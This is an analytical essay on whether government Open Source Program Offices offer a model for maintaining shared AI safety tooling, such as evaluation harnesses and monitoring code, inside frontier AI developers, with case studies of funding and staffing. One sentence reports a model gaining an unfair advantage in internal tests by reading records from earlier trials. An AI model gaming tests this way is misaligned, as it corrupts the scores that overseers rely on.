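# Government Open Source Program Offices as a model for sustaining shared safety tooling inside AI developers

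## What is an Open Source Program Office, and why compare it with an AI safety unit?

An Open Source Program Office (OSPO) is a unit that supports an organisation's use, release and joint development of open source software. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone run it, read its source code, change it and pass it on. Large technology companies set up the first OSPOs around 2000. More recently, ministries, cities and other public bodies have set up their own, often under another name.

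Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Several teams in one company may rely on the same testing software, which somebody has to maintain. Public bodies have a similar problem with the code they share, and one remedy they have tried is the Open Source Program Office (OSPO).

An organisation that uses open source code usually pays no licence fee, but it takes on other work that can justify having an office. It has to obey the licence, which may oblige it to publish its own changes, and it has to hear about security holes in time. It also depends on maintainers, the people who review changes, fix faults and keep the software working. They may be unpaid volunteers or employees of another firm. This work adds up because open source components are in more than 90 per cent of the digital infrastructure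 beneath industry and public services, according to *Public Sector Open Source Program Offices* (Linåker, Nummelin Carlberg and O'Riordan, 2026).

### Where the offices came from

Sun Microsystems, the computer company behind the Java programming language, had one of the earliest Open Source Program Offices (OSPOs). Meshed Insights' *What Did Sun's OSPO Do?* (2021) is a first-hand account by the office's second head. The office began in 1999 as a single employee inside a software division, became an official corporate function in 2005, and later moved to the chief technology officer's department with a direct line to the chief executive. Its staff advised product teams that were about to release code, wrote an internal playbook for releases, and ran meetings where engineers from across Sun shared their experiences. They also acted as ombudsman when outside projects complained about the company.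 Sun's lawyers continued to handle licence compliance.

Google opened its office in 2004 largely to get its compliance with open source licences in order, according to *How to create an open source program office*, a guide from the TODO Group, an industry network of OSPOs. By the guide's figures, which date from after 2016, the office had about 15 people serving some 72,000 employees. The staff included two lawyers, an outreach team and engineers who automated the licence checks. Microsoft's office supported some 60,000 software engineers and left the approval of their requests to about 300 local groups of business and legal reviewers. Netflix had no office and relied on a volunteer working group with a mailing list and a monthly meeting.

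The figures are old. The offices mostly did not maintain their companies' open source products, which matters a good deal for the comparison. Google's manager described the job as "facilitating and advising", and product teams at Google maintained most of their own projects.

The duties of OSPOs have since broadened. *The Evolution of the Open Source Program Office (OSPO)* (Aniszczyk, 2022) reports that 59 per cent of participants in the TODO Group's 2021 survey named licence compliance as a primary duty, down from 68 per cent, while engagement with outside programming communities rose from 48 to 56 per cent. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and their own mailing lists, so the sample probably over-represents people who favour OSPOs, yet 28 per cent still saw no business value in one.

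Two definitions of an Open Source Program Office (OSPO) are in common use. The TODO Group's glossary entry *Open Source Program Office* defines it as the "center of competency for an organization’s open source operations and structure". The OSPO Alliance, a European non-profit initiative, describes a "cross-functional team" that helps to steer open source strategy. Both networks accept that the form will vary. The TODO Group's list of the roles that OSPO staff play is more useful here. It includes the "gatekeeper", who enforces policy, and the "environmentalist", who keeps the projects an organisation depends on healthy through code review, security work, money or contributions. The same entry describes InnerSource, the use of open source working methods on code that stays inside one organisation, as closely related to open source and often part of the OSPO's work. Much of an AI developer's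 safety code would also stay inside the organisation.

As governments took up the model, the TODO Group revised the definition in July 2023 to cover offices outside the corporate sector (Linux Foundation, *TODO Group Releases OSPO Definition 2.0*, 2023). OpenForum Europe had published case studies of the offices in France, the city of Paris and the European Commission in 2022. Linåker and colleagues add Italy, the Spanish region of Galicia and the World Health Organization, and sort the 16 public offices they studied into six types.

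A company's OSPO serves business goals, while a public body's serves policy goals, such as reducing dependence on a single supplier. Linåker and colleagues note that public bodies have long relied on outside suppliers for technical skills, so few of their staff know open source or software engineering well. An OSPO partly fills that gap. Frontier AI developers employ many software engineers, so this reason for having an OSPO does not apply to them.

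### One test, from prompt to score

An evaluation harness is software that runs a set of tests on an AI model, scores the answers and records the results. One open source example is *Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The *Inspect* tutorial includes a small example.

The test is a table of cybersecurity questions, each with a target answer. One question asks how to store passwords securely for a login database. Its target is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt", which means irreversibly scrambling each password together with a random extra string. The harness sends the model the question without the target, preceded by an instruction to reply in a few words as a computer security expert. The model replies in free text, and a good reply may share almost no words with the target, so the harness uses a model to judge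 whether the two match. By default the model under test grades its own replies, but whoever runs the test can choose a different grader. The harness records each verdict, and at the end prints a summary and saves a log that people can read answer by answer.

Tests of agents, which are models that take actions with software tools, need more infrastructure. In another of the tutorial's examples, the model has to find a hidden string of text on a Linux machine. The harness starts a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), copies the files in, and gives the model a command line and the programming language Python. It allows three attempts and at most 30 messages, then checks whether the submitted answer contains the string.

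Every one of those steps can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the test had ambiguous instructions, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the test was repaired and the set-up around the model was made less restrictive, the model scored 95 per cent. Errors can also raise scores, as when Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading records left by earlier trials.

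CORE-Bench doesn't measure safety, but a fault of that size in a test of hacking ability, for example, would make a model look far less dangerous than it is. The people deciding whether to release it would have no reason to doubt the score.

Those people are the internal safety review unit, a group inside a developer that assesses a model's risks and advises on or decides its release or internal use. The software they rely on is part of the developer's shared safety tooling, which means the evaluation harnesses, test suites (collections of tests with a common aim), secure test environments such as the sandbox above, and monitoring code that several teams depend on. Monitoring code tracks what a model does in use and flags suspicious actions. "AI safety unit" could mean the reviewers or the people who look after the tools. An OSPO is much more like the second group, and whether one office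 should do both jobs is a separate question.

### Code that everyone needs and nobody has to fix

Suppose ten teams use the same harness, and each loses three days a year to a fault that would take ten days to repair. In a year, the repair would save the company thirty days, but the team that did it would save only three. In general, if a repair takes *c* days and saves each of *n* teams *b* days, the company gains whenever *nb* > *c*, while a team acting alone gains only if *b* > *c*. When only the first condition holds, the repair is worth doing but no team has a reason to do it. Each does better by free-riding, or using the shared tool without contributing to its upkeep. Managers can change this incentive by rewarding the work or by making it somebody's job.

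Meanwhile, a harness keeps developing new faults because it depends on model providers' interfaces, the programs that run sandboxes, and third-party libraries, all of which change. After a change, a test that worked last year may stop running or, worse, run and give a different number. An older edition of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect guide used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its examples; the current edition uses GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic points out that once a model passes every solvable task, a test can still detect a decline but can no longer detect improvement.

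Anthropic's engineers write that a suite of tests needs "ongoing attention and clear ownership". After trying several arrangements, they found it worked best for dedicated teams to own the core infrastructure while subject experts and product teams wrote most of the tests and ran them. This is one company's account of its own work, without figures and mainly about product quality, but it is evidence from inside a frontier developer. The division of labour resembles that of the Microsoft office, which provides shared tools centrally and leaves decisions to the teams. However, Anthropic's central teams own the code, which an OSPO seldom does.

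An OSPO can provide a view across the whole organisation. *How Do Open Source Program Offices Make OSS and AI Work?* (2025), the TODO Group's summary of a 2025 conference session, includes an example from Natali Vlatko, who leads Cisco's OSPO. An outside open source project had paused its releases for lack of maintainers. The office discovered that many Cisco teams depended on the project, which no single team had been in a position to see. It put those teams in touch with one another, added Cisco to the project's public list of adopters, and helped with blog posts and testimonials. This help consisted of introductions and publicity, and did not include paying a maintainer.

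### The claim, and who has made it

The claim being tested is that governments' experience with OSPOs offers a usable model for shared safety tooling inside an AI developer. It has three parts, and each could be wrong even if the others are right.

- **Pooling** means that several organisations or teams pay jointly for software that all of them use. The government evidence concerns public bodies that split a bill. The inference is that a developer's teams would put staff or budget into one harness when each could build its own.
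- **Project governance** is the set of rules about who may change the shared code, whose needs come first and who settles disputes. Teams can pool money happily and still quarrel over what to spend it on.
- **Long-term maintenance** means that the code still works after the people who started it have moved on. A project with plenty of money and sensible rules can fail here if only one person understands it.

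There are obvious reasons to doubt that the government approach would transfer to an AI developer. Sharing ought to be easier inside a company, because a chief executive could order one team to maintain the harness, whereas two cities are separate legal bodies with no common superior. However, secrecy ought to make sharing harder. A city can publish its code and hope that strangers will improve it, but a developer has to keep some safety tests private, because a model trained on the answers will pass for the wrong reason.

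The point about the chief executive is weaker than it looks, because corporate OSPOs have always had a boss who could give orders, and some have failed anyway. The TODO Group's *What mature OSPOs get right* (2026), a practitioner's account based on two decades of work with such offices, lists the usual causes. An office without an executive sponsor has no one to defend it at the first reorganisation. Funding given as a favour by another department disappears the first time budgets are tight. Engineers resist the office when they come to see it as the "police". These are one adviser's observations, not a count of cases, but none of these causes is specific to open source.

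Nobody appears to have proposed the OSPO as a model for safety tooling or safety units inside a frontier developer, so the comparison is an inference rather than an established position. There are several related proposals. Zavras (2025), in *Navigating the AI Jungle*, argued that OSPOs should lead AI governance in organisations that adopt AI, and Madhusudanan (2026), in *Poisoning the well*, made a similar case from inside the OSPO of the bank NatWest. Jiménez Santamaría (2026), in *What Agentic AI Asks of Open Source Strategy*, proposed that OSPOs help set standards and audit requirements for AI agents. The closest in name is a consultant's blog post, hemju's *The AI OSPO*, which describes an office that would vet, monitor and retire the models a company uses. All four concern organisations that mainly use AI and want to govern what they adopt, and none discusses the upkeep of a developer's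 own safety tests.

Writers who look inside frontier developers tend to use other institutional models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) starts from corporate auditing. A Lawfare article reports the view of Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School that any internal team will be swept away unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Both address oversight, meaning who can check whom, and a well-maintained harness would not settle that.

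Work on shared tools has mostly focused on sharing between organisations. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting known as the Columbia Convening, calls for more open safety research and tooling. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, to write common specifications for assessing AI systems, as the company explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Most of the government evidence also concerns sharing between organisations.

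## How are government OSPOs set up and staffed?

Most government OSPOs are small. When researchers interviewed them, the City of Paris's OSPO had one person, inside an IT department of about 550, and the French national office had three. A few others were much larger and wrote software themselves.

Linåker and colleagues have published the fullest description of these offices. In spring 2023 they searched the European Union, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland for public sector OSPOs and listed 23. They picked 12 that differed in level of government, region, aims and age, then added four to compare offices of the same kind. One of the 16, Code for Romania, is a non-profit outside government, included for contrast. They held 17 interviews of about an hour each with 18 representatives, usually one per office, and usually the person who ran it.

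Two focus groups then reviewed the results. Seven of the ten people invited came to the first, which covered national, institution-centric and academic offices. Only three of ten came to the second, so fewer outsiders checked the findings on local and association-based offices.

The count of 23 depends on how one defines an OSPO. One source for the list was the EU OSPO Network, which the City of Paris and the European Commission founded in 2021. The network's *About the network* defines an OSPO loosely as any organisation working on strategies to prepare public services for open source. The Commission also commissioned the research, helped choose the cases and was one of them. Interviewees could correct or withdraw their statements, which reduces errors but also lets the head of an office remove anything unflattering.

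### Six types of office

Linåker and colleagues sorted the offices mainly by who hosts them and whom they serve. Staffing is given in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee.

| Type | Host | Sponsor | Source of money | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Ministry or agency in charge of digital government | Executive management | Dedicated internal budget | 3–70 |
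| Institution-centric | IT department of one large institution | Executive management | Dedicated internal budget | 2–4 |
| Local government | IT department of a city, municipality or region | Executive management or local politicians | Dedicated internal budget | 3–30 |
| Association-based | Association that public bodies belong to or own | Member bodies, through a general council | Membership fees | 1–10 |
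| Academic | University or research centre, sometimes its technology transfer office | Executive management | Dedicated internal budget | 2–10 |
| Independent, with OSPO-like functions | Non-profit outside government (one case) | Individual members, through a general council | Mainly grants, donations and sponsorship | 25 |

All six types have people who run the office, handle legal questions and manage relations with programmers and users. Four of the types often have engineers too, but institution-centric and academic offices typically do not, which explains most of the difference in size.

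The ranges are approximate. Paris has a one-person office, which is below the minimum for local offices, and the Dutch tax administration's one-person office is below the minimum for the institution-centric type. At the top end, the only figure near 70 in the descriptions of the national offices is the 67 people Germany's centre hoped to employ; a small team was still piloting it at the time. The study came out in 2026, but all the headcounts date from the earlier interviews.

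Offices also borrow people who don't appear in counts of dedicated staff. The single employee of the Dutch tax administration's office can call on lawyers, security officers, policy officers and software architects elsewhere in the organisation. OS2, an association of Danish municipalities, has a secretariat of four, and nine employees of its members oversee particular projects part-time. The TODO Group notes that new corporate offices often borrow legal and security specialists from other departments too. It also advises making the first hire a respected engineer, because engineers across the company will be more receptive to such a person than to a policy specialist.

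A dedicated budget can still disappear. *Advancing Digital Government through Open Source Indicators* (Linåker and Muto, 2025), a survey of 16 digitally advanced countries, found that Malta and Iceland both started programmes to promote open source in the early 2010s, but these faded within a few years. Another agency later took up the work in Iceland, while the responsible agency in Malta no longer gives active support.

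*How to Build an Open-Source Program Office* (Emendabili, Sandoval Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Inter-American Development Bank, suggests other ways to fund an office. The office could replace an overpriced commercial system, have the savings verified, and use them to hire people who then look for similar contracts to replace. Agencies could also pool contributions. These ideas come from interviews with practitioners, and the guide doesn't compare how long offices last under each arrangement.

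### What the offices do

Emendabili and colleagues divide an OSPO's work into strategy, legal compliance, technical oversight and relations with outside communities. They advise a new office to begin with a narrow mandate suited to its institution's needs and existing capacity. The European offices do all four kinds of work, but in very different proportions.

Strategy mostly means turning a law or policy into steps a department can take. In France, Italy and Germany, laws or coalition agreements tell public bodies to consider open source when they acquire software, and the national offices provide guidance. Inside a single institution, the job can be more basic. The open source specialist at the Dutch tax administration told the researchers that people there believed they did not use open source, although it made up 80 or 90 per cent of their software development process.

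A software catalogue lists programs that public bodies have built or already use, so that others can find and reuse them. Catalogues help because, as Germany's interviewee said, people at one end of the country often don't know what people at the other end are developing. Several catalogues use publiccode.yml, a standard format for a small file that describes a program and is stored with its code. Catalogue software can read the file automatically, so a team can write one description and have its program appear in regional, national and European listings.

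According to Linåker and Muto, every program in the French government's public catalogue uses the publiccode.yml format, and Italy and the Netherlands have adopted it too. The European Commission's OSPO has built a catalogue that collects entries from the national ones, according to its slides in *Webinar on OSPOs* (2025), hosted by the Commission's Open Source Observatory (OSOR). The format also needs upkeep, and in February 2026 the Commission's OSPO presented proposals for governing and maintaining the publiccode.yml tools (listed on the EU OSPO Network's *Resources* page).

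Spain's law, by contrast, obliges public bodies to list the applications they acquire in a national catalogue. Only public bodies can see the catalogue, and it isn't limited to open source. It is the closer precedent for a frontier developer, which could list its evaluation harnesses and test suites for its own staff without publishing them. A listing would help teams find tools, but someone would still have to fix the tools' faults.

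Offices also check code before a team releases it. The checks usually cover security, intellectual property and whether anyone will look after the project's outside users. At the European Commission, a scan identifies the licences of the code and its dependencies. The French employment service asks who else would find the software useful and how many potential users there are. Institution-centric offices try to keep this approval process simple. The Commission changed its rules to remove legal barriers, and its OSPO reports that approval to publish now takes less time.

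Someone has to track licences and components after a public body releases code or when it takes in code from outside. The German centre maintains a list of accepted licences and requires a software bill of materials (an inventory of a program's components) for everything in its catalogue. The Commission makes such inventories for single projects, but they don't cover the full chain of dependencies or the whole institution. In Paris, the IT department records every open source component it uses, with its version and what depends on it, so staff can see which systems are affected when someone reports a vulnerability.

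An inventory of that kind could be useful for shared safety tooling. If a developer's engineers found that a shared grading program had been rejecting correct answers, they could look up which tests used it and which past results to recheck. Public offices don't use their inventories to trace test results, so this would extend the practice.

Training is common but limited. National offices mostly write guidelines and leave workshops to networks such as France's Blue Hats, a community of civil servants and others interested in open source. The Commission's office runs training programmes and internal hackathons, aimed partly at middle managers who may not know that an open source policy exists.

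### Offices that advise and offices that build

An office can do all of this without maintaining any particular program, but some offices maintain programs too. Bratislava's office builds the city's digital services and had 16 full-time and about ten part-time employees, including developers and product managers. The office in Ventspils, Latvia, develops software for the city and also runs systems for neighbouring municipalities.

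Germany's Centre for Digital Sovereignty (ZenDiS) is the most ambitious software builder among these offices. The federal government has owned the company since it was founded in December 2022. According to ZenDiS, a 2019 market analysis for the interior ministry had found critical dependence on individual technology suppliers. ZenDiS's main product is openDesk, an office suite for civil servants that combines existing open source programs, including Nextcloud for documents, Element for chat and Jitsi for video calls. When ZenDiS improves one of these components, it contributes the change to the organisation that develops the component.

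By April 2026 the federal administration had 8,475 licences for the openDesk suite in regular operation, up from 7,696 at the end of 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Entwicklung und Finanzierung des Zentrums für Digitale Souveränität der Öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2026), which contains the government's answers to questions from the opposition party Die Linke. But the administration was not yet using openDesk as a standalone replacement for commercial software, and the government could not say how many workplaces had stopped using Microsoft's products.

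The centre also runs openCode, a platform where public bodies develop and share code. According to Die Linke, more than 10,800 people use it in over 5,500 projects. In April 2026, the government had a contract with the centre to develop openDesk but none to develop openCode further. It planned no permanent contract for openCode and had told the centre to propose, by the end of the year, a lasting way to fund it.

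Under the founding plan, Germany's states would become co-owners in a second phase, but after more than three years the federal government was still the only owner. heise online's *Digital sovereignty* reported that the interior ministry dismissed one managing director, Jutta Horstmann, six months after her appointment in October 2024. A second, Alexander Pockrandt, left later, according to heise online. The government's answers give no headcount, so they don't show whether the centre reached its target of 67 staff.

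An office that builds software has to fund it every year, and the German record suggests that heavy use does not guarantee the money. An AI developer's central tools team could have the same problem if managers funded it one project at a time. A standing budget would avoid this, but managers would have fewer occasions to ask whether the tools are still worth having.

### The closest match to a unit inside a company

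An institution-centric office serves one large organisation from within. Linåker and colleagues found this type the most like an industry OSPO, because its focus is mainly internal and it supports a large IT workforce. They studied three cases. An office at a frontier developer would have a similar structure, with a small group serving many engineering teams under one employer.

The European Commission's office opened in 2020 as the first item in a ten-point action plan. It had about three full-time-equivalent staff, based in the Commission's internal IT department. They carry out the open source strategy and connect departments with one another and with outside projects. They have also set up three "labs" where staff can try open source products. According to the OSOR slides, more than 30 per cent of the Commission's internal code repositories were open to colleagues by May 2025, about three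 times the share in 2021. The target is 90 per cent, with an increase of 5 per cent a year. If that means percentage points, reaching the target will take about twelve years. The slides don't include a figure for how much of the open code colleagues reuse.

The Dutch tax administration's OSPO is part of the chief technology officer's department. It had one full-time employee for about 3,500 developers, with room for four more. Google's OSPO, according to the older figures, had about one person for every 4,800 employees. The first ratio counts only developers and the second counts all employees, so they aren't strictly comparable, but having very few staff relative to the size of the organization seems normal for an office that mainly advises.

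The French employment service had about 3,000 IT staff in 300 development teams and no central open source office. A lead engineer in each team gave advice on open source. The service was also planning a monthly meeting, much like the volunteer group at Netflix, where lawyers, engineers, security experts and users would answer questions about what to release.

In all three cases, the central office coordinates and advises, while the product teams write and maintain the code. This limits the comparison, because the type of office that best fits a company's structure doesn't supply the maintainers that a shared harness needs most. An AI developer that copied it would get two to four people who know which teams rely on which tools and can bring those teams together.

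Engineers could come from a separate team, as at Anthropic, or the office could employ them itself, as Bratislava's does. Bratislava builds services for the public, though, so its staffing is a poor guide to how many engineers an internal harness would need. An inward-facing office may be able to grow into a provider of shared infrastructure. The Dutch interior ministry's OSPO, which Linåker and Muto class as institution-centric, presented a plan in November 2025 for a code platform serving all Dutch public bodies, but had not begun the pilot at that point.

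An advisory office and a maintenance team should also last for different lengths of time. Linåker and colleagues write that an OSPO would ideally fade away as its organisation learns to manage open source without help. They say this has begun to happen in the IT industry, but they don't expect it soon in government. Fading away makes sense for an office that gives advice, but a harness needs a maintainer for as long as anyone relies on its scores.

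### Do the offices improve anything?

Linåker and colleagues describe how the offices work but do not measure whether they improve outcomes. They leave the offices' effect on public services to later research. They could not have measured this effect with their design, because they studied only offices that existed in 2023 and had no comparison group of similar institutions without an office.

The offices collect little data on their own results. Of the three institution-centric cases, only the Commission regularly reports figures to management. The Dutch tax administration and the French employment service had no established metrics. The French national office lacked the resources for systematic tracking, though its representative thought it would be worthwhile. Italy and Germany count the public bodies that register in their catalogues and the projects they publish. Bratislava comes closer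 to measuring results by surveying residents' satisfaction with the online services it builds.

German procurement figures give a rare view of what happens after a government sets up an office. The ministries' answers in the Bundestag document add up to 464 federal software development contracts in 2025, excluding the intelligence services. The government ordered 109 of these, or 23 per cent, entirely as open source. By December, ministries had published the code from about 53 of them, and about 14 were on openCode. (The last two totals are approximate because one ministry reported more publications on openCode than publications altogether.) Three years after the centre was founded, most new federal software was still not open source, and ministries published most of what they released somewhere other than on the centre's platform. There are no figures from an earlier year to compare with,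 so we can't tell whether the centre made a difference.

Linåker and Muto have proposed indicators in 13 areas to measure public-sector support for open source more consistently in international rankings of digital government. For OSPOs, a country would count its offices at each level of government and the public bodies they support each year, and calculate the share of offices with a written mandate that matches policy goals. For software catalogues, it would count the programs listed, rate how well the entries follow publiccode.yml, and record the percentage of public bodies that use the catalogue. Officials who reviewed the list thought it too long to adopt in full and warned that some measures would be hard to compare between countries. The researchers leave the choice of priorities to others.

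Most of these indicators measure whether support exists and how much activity there is. A few go further, such as how much software public bodies reuse from one another and the share of local governments that report savings. None measures whether a listed program still works, how long faults stay open, or how many people understand the code, so a country could score well even if its catalogue were full of abandoned software. A developer that wanted to know whether a central office was helping its safety tools would have to track those things itself, starting before the office opened to have a baseline.

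## How do public bodies split the cost and control of shared code?

Many municipalities are too small to develop their own software, so some develop it together through an association. The association serves as a single legal body that can hire suppliers and maintain the code, and it has rules for deciding what to build. Linåker and colleagues studied three: OS2 in Denmark, the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG), and Open Cities (Otevřená města) in the Czech Republic.

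| | OS2 | VNG | Open Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 80 of 98 Danish municipalities, some regions and national agencies | 342 municipalities | 19 municipalities, 2 regions |
| Shared software | About 25 projects | Signalen | Six projects, including Cityvizor |
| Staff for this work | Secretariat of four | One person | About 12, mostly part-time |
| Who writes the code | Mostly outside suppliers | Mostly a City of Amsterdam team | Partly its own six developers |
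| How members pay | Membership fee, plus a contribution to each project they join | Voluntary contributions to Signalen | Membership fee |

These figures are probably about three years old. By 2025 OS2 had 26 products, according to *Open source i den offentlige sektor* (2025), a report by Denmark's digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen. Open Cities includes only a small share of its country's roughly 6,000 municipalities, but it covers more than a third of the population because its members include large cities and regions.

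### How the associations charge

OS2 members pay a membership fee that funds the secretariat, and those who use a product also pay into a separate budget for that product.

One of OS2's standard contracts, the *Tilslutningsaftale til FlytJord.dk® samarbejdet*, shows how the second charge works. FlytJord is a system for notifying the authorities when someone moves soil between sites. Anyone can download the code for free, but a municipality that joins the project pays a joining fee, an annual fee due on 1 January, and an operating charge that depends on its size. The annual fee covers fault repairs, updates and their testing, small additions, and coordination. A municipality can leave only on 1 January and must give six months' notice, so OS2 knows by July who will still be paying the following year. The contract uses 2019 as the base year for its prices, and the terms may have changed since.

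The association Open Cities (Otevřená města) spends its membership fees on software for all its members and sells services to non-members. In an undated proposal to the city of Prague, it put the annual membership of five Prague districts at 273,179 Czech crowns in total, or about 55,000 each. One option for the city itself was a fee of 2 million crowns a year, with an annual plan so that Prague could measure what it got for the money. The association was asking Prague for the most money even though the city was the member best able to manage without it. In the accompanying offer, the association acknowledged that Prague already had its own expertise through the company Operátor ICT.

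With separate budgets, a Danish municipality doesn't pay for products it never uses, but each product needs its own funders. A common fee can keep a little-used tool going, although members then have less control over where their money goes. A frontier developer would have the same choice between charging teams for each tool and funding all the tools from one budget.

### Three recurring costs

Linåker and colleagues found that the associations have three main costs in common. The first is the core team of developers who write and repair the software. The second is a product owner, who coordinates the work and maintains the plan. Ideally, the product owner works for a member municipality and so has colleagues who use the product. The third is oversight of the code base, which includes reviewing changes and checking that the code complies with licences and regulations.

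The study doesn't cover how a typical budget divides among the three. Product owners seem to be scarce. OS2 had nine, all part-time, for about 25 projects, so most projects had none unless some owners looked after several. That was partly deliberate. In a decision chart from OS2 (2020), each finished product goes to one of three levels, and a product at the lowest level is available "as is", with no organisation around it.

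If a project's upkeep costs *F* a year and each municipality will pay at most *p*, the project needs at least *F*/*p* municipalities. OS2's chief executive told the researchers that some projects need 20 to 40 municipalities while others manage with 2 to 5. If each municipality would pay the same maximum for either kind of project, the larger projects would cost 4 to 20 times as much to run as the smaller ones. OS2forms, which municipalities use to build online services, falls between the two groups, with eleven municipalities funding it jointly, according to Linåker and Muto (2024), in *Software Reuse through Open Source Software in the Public Sector*.

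OS2 tries to find funders before anyone writes code. In the 2020 chart, OS2 first looks for an existing product when a municipality brings it a need. If none is suitable, it asks other municipalities whether they are interested, sets up a project organisation, talks to suppliers and raises the money before inviting bids. A project that attracts too little interest never starts, which disappoints the municipality that proposed it but costs less than discovering the lack of interest later.

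An AI developer has far fewer teams than Denmark has municipalities, so there might not be enough teams to support a harness that needed 20 to 40 payers. But each team can contribute more. If a harness needs two full-time engineers, or ten working days a week, ten teams could each give one day a week. Ten people who each spend a day a week on the code would probably know it less well than two full-time engineers, so it might be better for the teams to contribute budget and let a core team hire the engineers.

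### The Signalen sums

Signalen is a system that Dutch municipalities use to receive and process reports about public spaces, such as an overflowing bin. The City of Amsterdam built it first and others joined later, the reverse of how an OS2 project starts. When Linåker and colleagues held their interviews, about 15 municipalities were together paying a third of the development costs and Amsterdam the rest. The project was estimated to need 30 to 40 contributing municipalities to be sustainable in the longer term.

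If the 15 other contributors split their third of the cost equally, each pays 2.2 per cent of the total. Amsterdam pays 66.7 per cent, 30 times as much as any other contributor. The table shows what would happen if more municipalities joined or Amsterdam left, assuming the same total cost and equal shares among the other contributors.

| Arrangement | Each contributor pays | Amsterdam pays |
|---|---|---|
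| 15 contributors and Amsterdam, as reported | 2.2% | 66.7% |
| 30 contributors at the present fee | 2.2% | 33.3% |
| 40 contributors at the present fee | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| 30 equal payers, Amsterdam among them | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 equal payers, Amsterdam among them | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 15 contributors, Amsterdam gone | 6.7% | 0% |

At the present fee, 45 equal payers would cover the whole cost. With 30 to 40, either Amsterdam keeps paying more than the others or everyone else's fee rises. If all municipalities paid equally, the fee would rise by 12.5 per cent with 40 of them and by 50 per cent with 30.

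A larger pool therefore wouldn't save the current contributors money, because Amsterdam is subsidising them, but it would make them less dependent on Amsterdam. If Amsterdam withdrew today, the fee for the other 15 would triple, and some would presumably leave, raising it further for those who stayed. With 30 equal payers, losing one would raise everyone else's share only from 3.3 to 3.4 per cent.

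Both assumptions are rough. Municipalities differ greatly in size, and a fair fee would probably vary with size, as FlytJord's operating charge does. The total cost would probably rise, because new users need support and ask for features.

Signalen's code, at least, has moved since the interviews. Linåker and Muto reported in 2024 that the intention was to transfer ownership from Amsterdam to VNG. OSS-register's *Signals backend*, an entry in a Dutch government software register, lists the main code under VNG but notes that the project has moved to a separate "Signalen" account on GitHub. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Signalen*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, describes the project as active. Neither entry lists how many municipalities pay, and moving the code wouldn't change who does, so it isn't clear whether Amsterdam still pays most of the cost.

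VNG also manages a fund for joint services that every Dutch municipality must pay into. The 2026 contribution is €4.64 per inhabitant (VNG, 2026), or €232,000 for a town of 50,000 people. The members' general meeting sets the amount each year, and the national government adds subsidies. Among other things, the fund pays for a round-the-clock security service that handles about 4,000 reports and questions a year. VNG (2025) proposed to its members that municipalities do most of their digital work collectively, adopting this approach step by step with a funding plan for each part.

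A company's central budget is more like this fund than like Signalen's voluntary contributions, because management can set the amount and no team can avoid paying.

### Is free-riding really rare?

OS2's chief executive told the researchers that municipalities choose whether to join a project and share its expenses, and that it "seldom happens" that one is unwilling. This would be encouraging for anyone hoping to sustain shared safety tooling through voluntary contributions, but the chief executive has an interest in making the association look healthy, and the study does not report how many municipalities use OS2's products without paying.

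Digitaliseringsstyrelsen describes the arrangement as less voluntary. It says that users commit money when they join a project, and that OS2's basic principle is that use brings an obligation. Under the FlytJord contract, a municipality can download the code and run it alone for free, but it has to pay for the maintained service and a say in its future. If it stops paying or doesn't participate actively, OS2 can exclude it from the shared tools and decision-making until it complies. If the breach continues, OS2 can end the contract immediately, and the municipality still owes the fees for the notice period.

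OS2 can cancel every user's contract if it finds that the users as a group have become passive. This suggests that OS2 relies on more than goodwill. The clause isn't evidence that municipalities often default, because contracts often provide for things that seldom happen.

The chief executive may well be right about the municipalities that OS2 deals with, but OS2 might never hear of one that took the code and hired its own supplier. A fair test would compare the number of municipalities running each product with the number paying for it. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen doesn't say how many pay, but it reports that 28 municipalities use OS2valghalla, which helps them staff polling stations, and 80 use OS2kitos, which keeps track of their IT systems and contracts.

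Even paying members may expect too much for their money. *OS²*, an undated blog post by a visitor to one of the association's general assemblies, describes suppliers asking OS2 to remind municipalities that open source does not mean free support. The post also gives an example of one member's spending benefiting the rest. After a municipality found that someone had attached devices to its public library computers to record what people typed, it paid a supplier to change OS2borgerPC, the system on those computers, so that it would alert staff when anyone plugged in or removed a USB device. Every other municipality using the system could then have the same protection.

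Oskari, a Finnish program for publishing maps online, has a more lopsided arrangement. The National Land Survey of Finland started the project and estimates that it does about 95 per cent of the development, according to Linåker's *Public Sector Open Source Projects*. Eight members of a joint forum, most of them Finnish public bodies, each pay the Survey €5,000 a year. The resulting €40,000 helps to pay for a community manager, an annual meeting and technical support, but it is far less than the cost of the five people the Survey assigns to Oskari. Many users expect the Survey to do most of the work, though it keeps encouraging others to contribute.

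By the definition used here, neither the eight nor Signalen's 15 contributors are free-riding. They all pay something, but their payments don't cover the cost of the software. A project can therefore have few free riders and still depend heavily on one sponsor. An AI developer that counted only how many teams contributed to a harness could miss that dependence.

OS2's main sanction, denying the shared version of a system to those who haven't paid, would also be a poor fit for safety tools. It makes sense for a municipality that hasn't paid for a soil-reporting system, but an AI developer wants all its teams to run the safety tests, including any that have contributed nothing. The developer could still make those teams wait longer for new features.

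### Who decides what gets built

In Signalen, a general steering group handles the finances and broad strategy, while a technical steering group plans the work and carries out the roadmap. Linåker and colleagues don't say who sits on either group or how votes are divided, which matters because one city pays two thirds of the bill.

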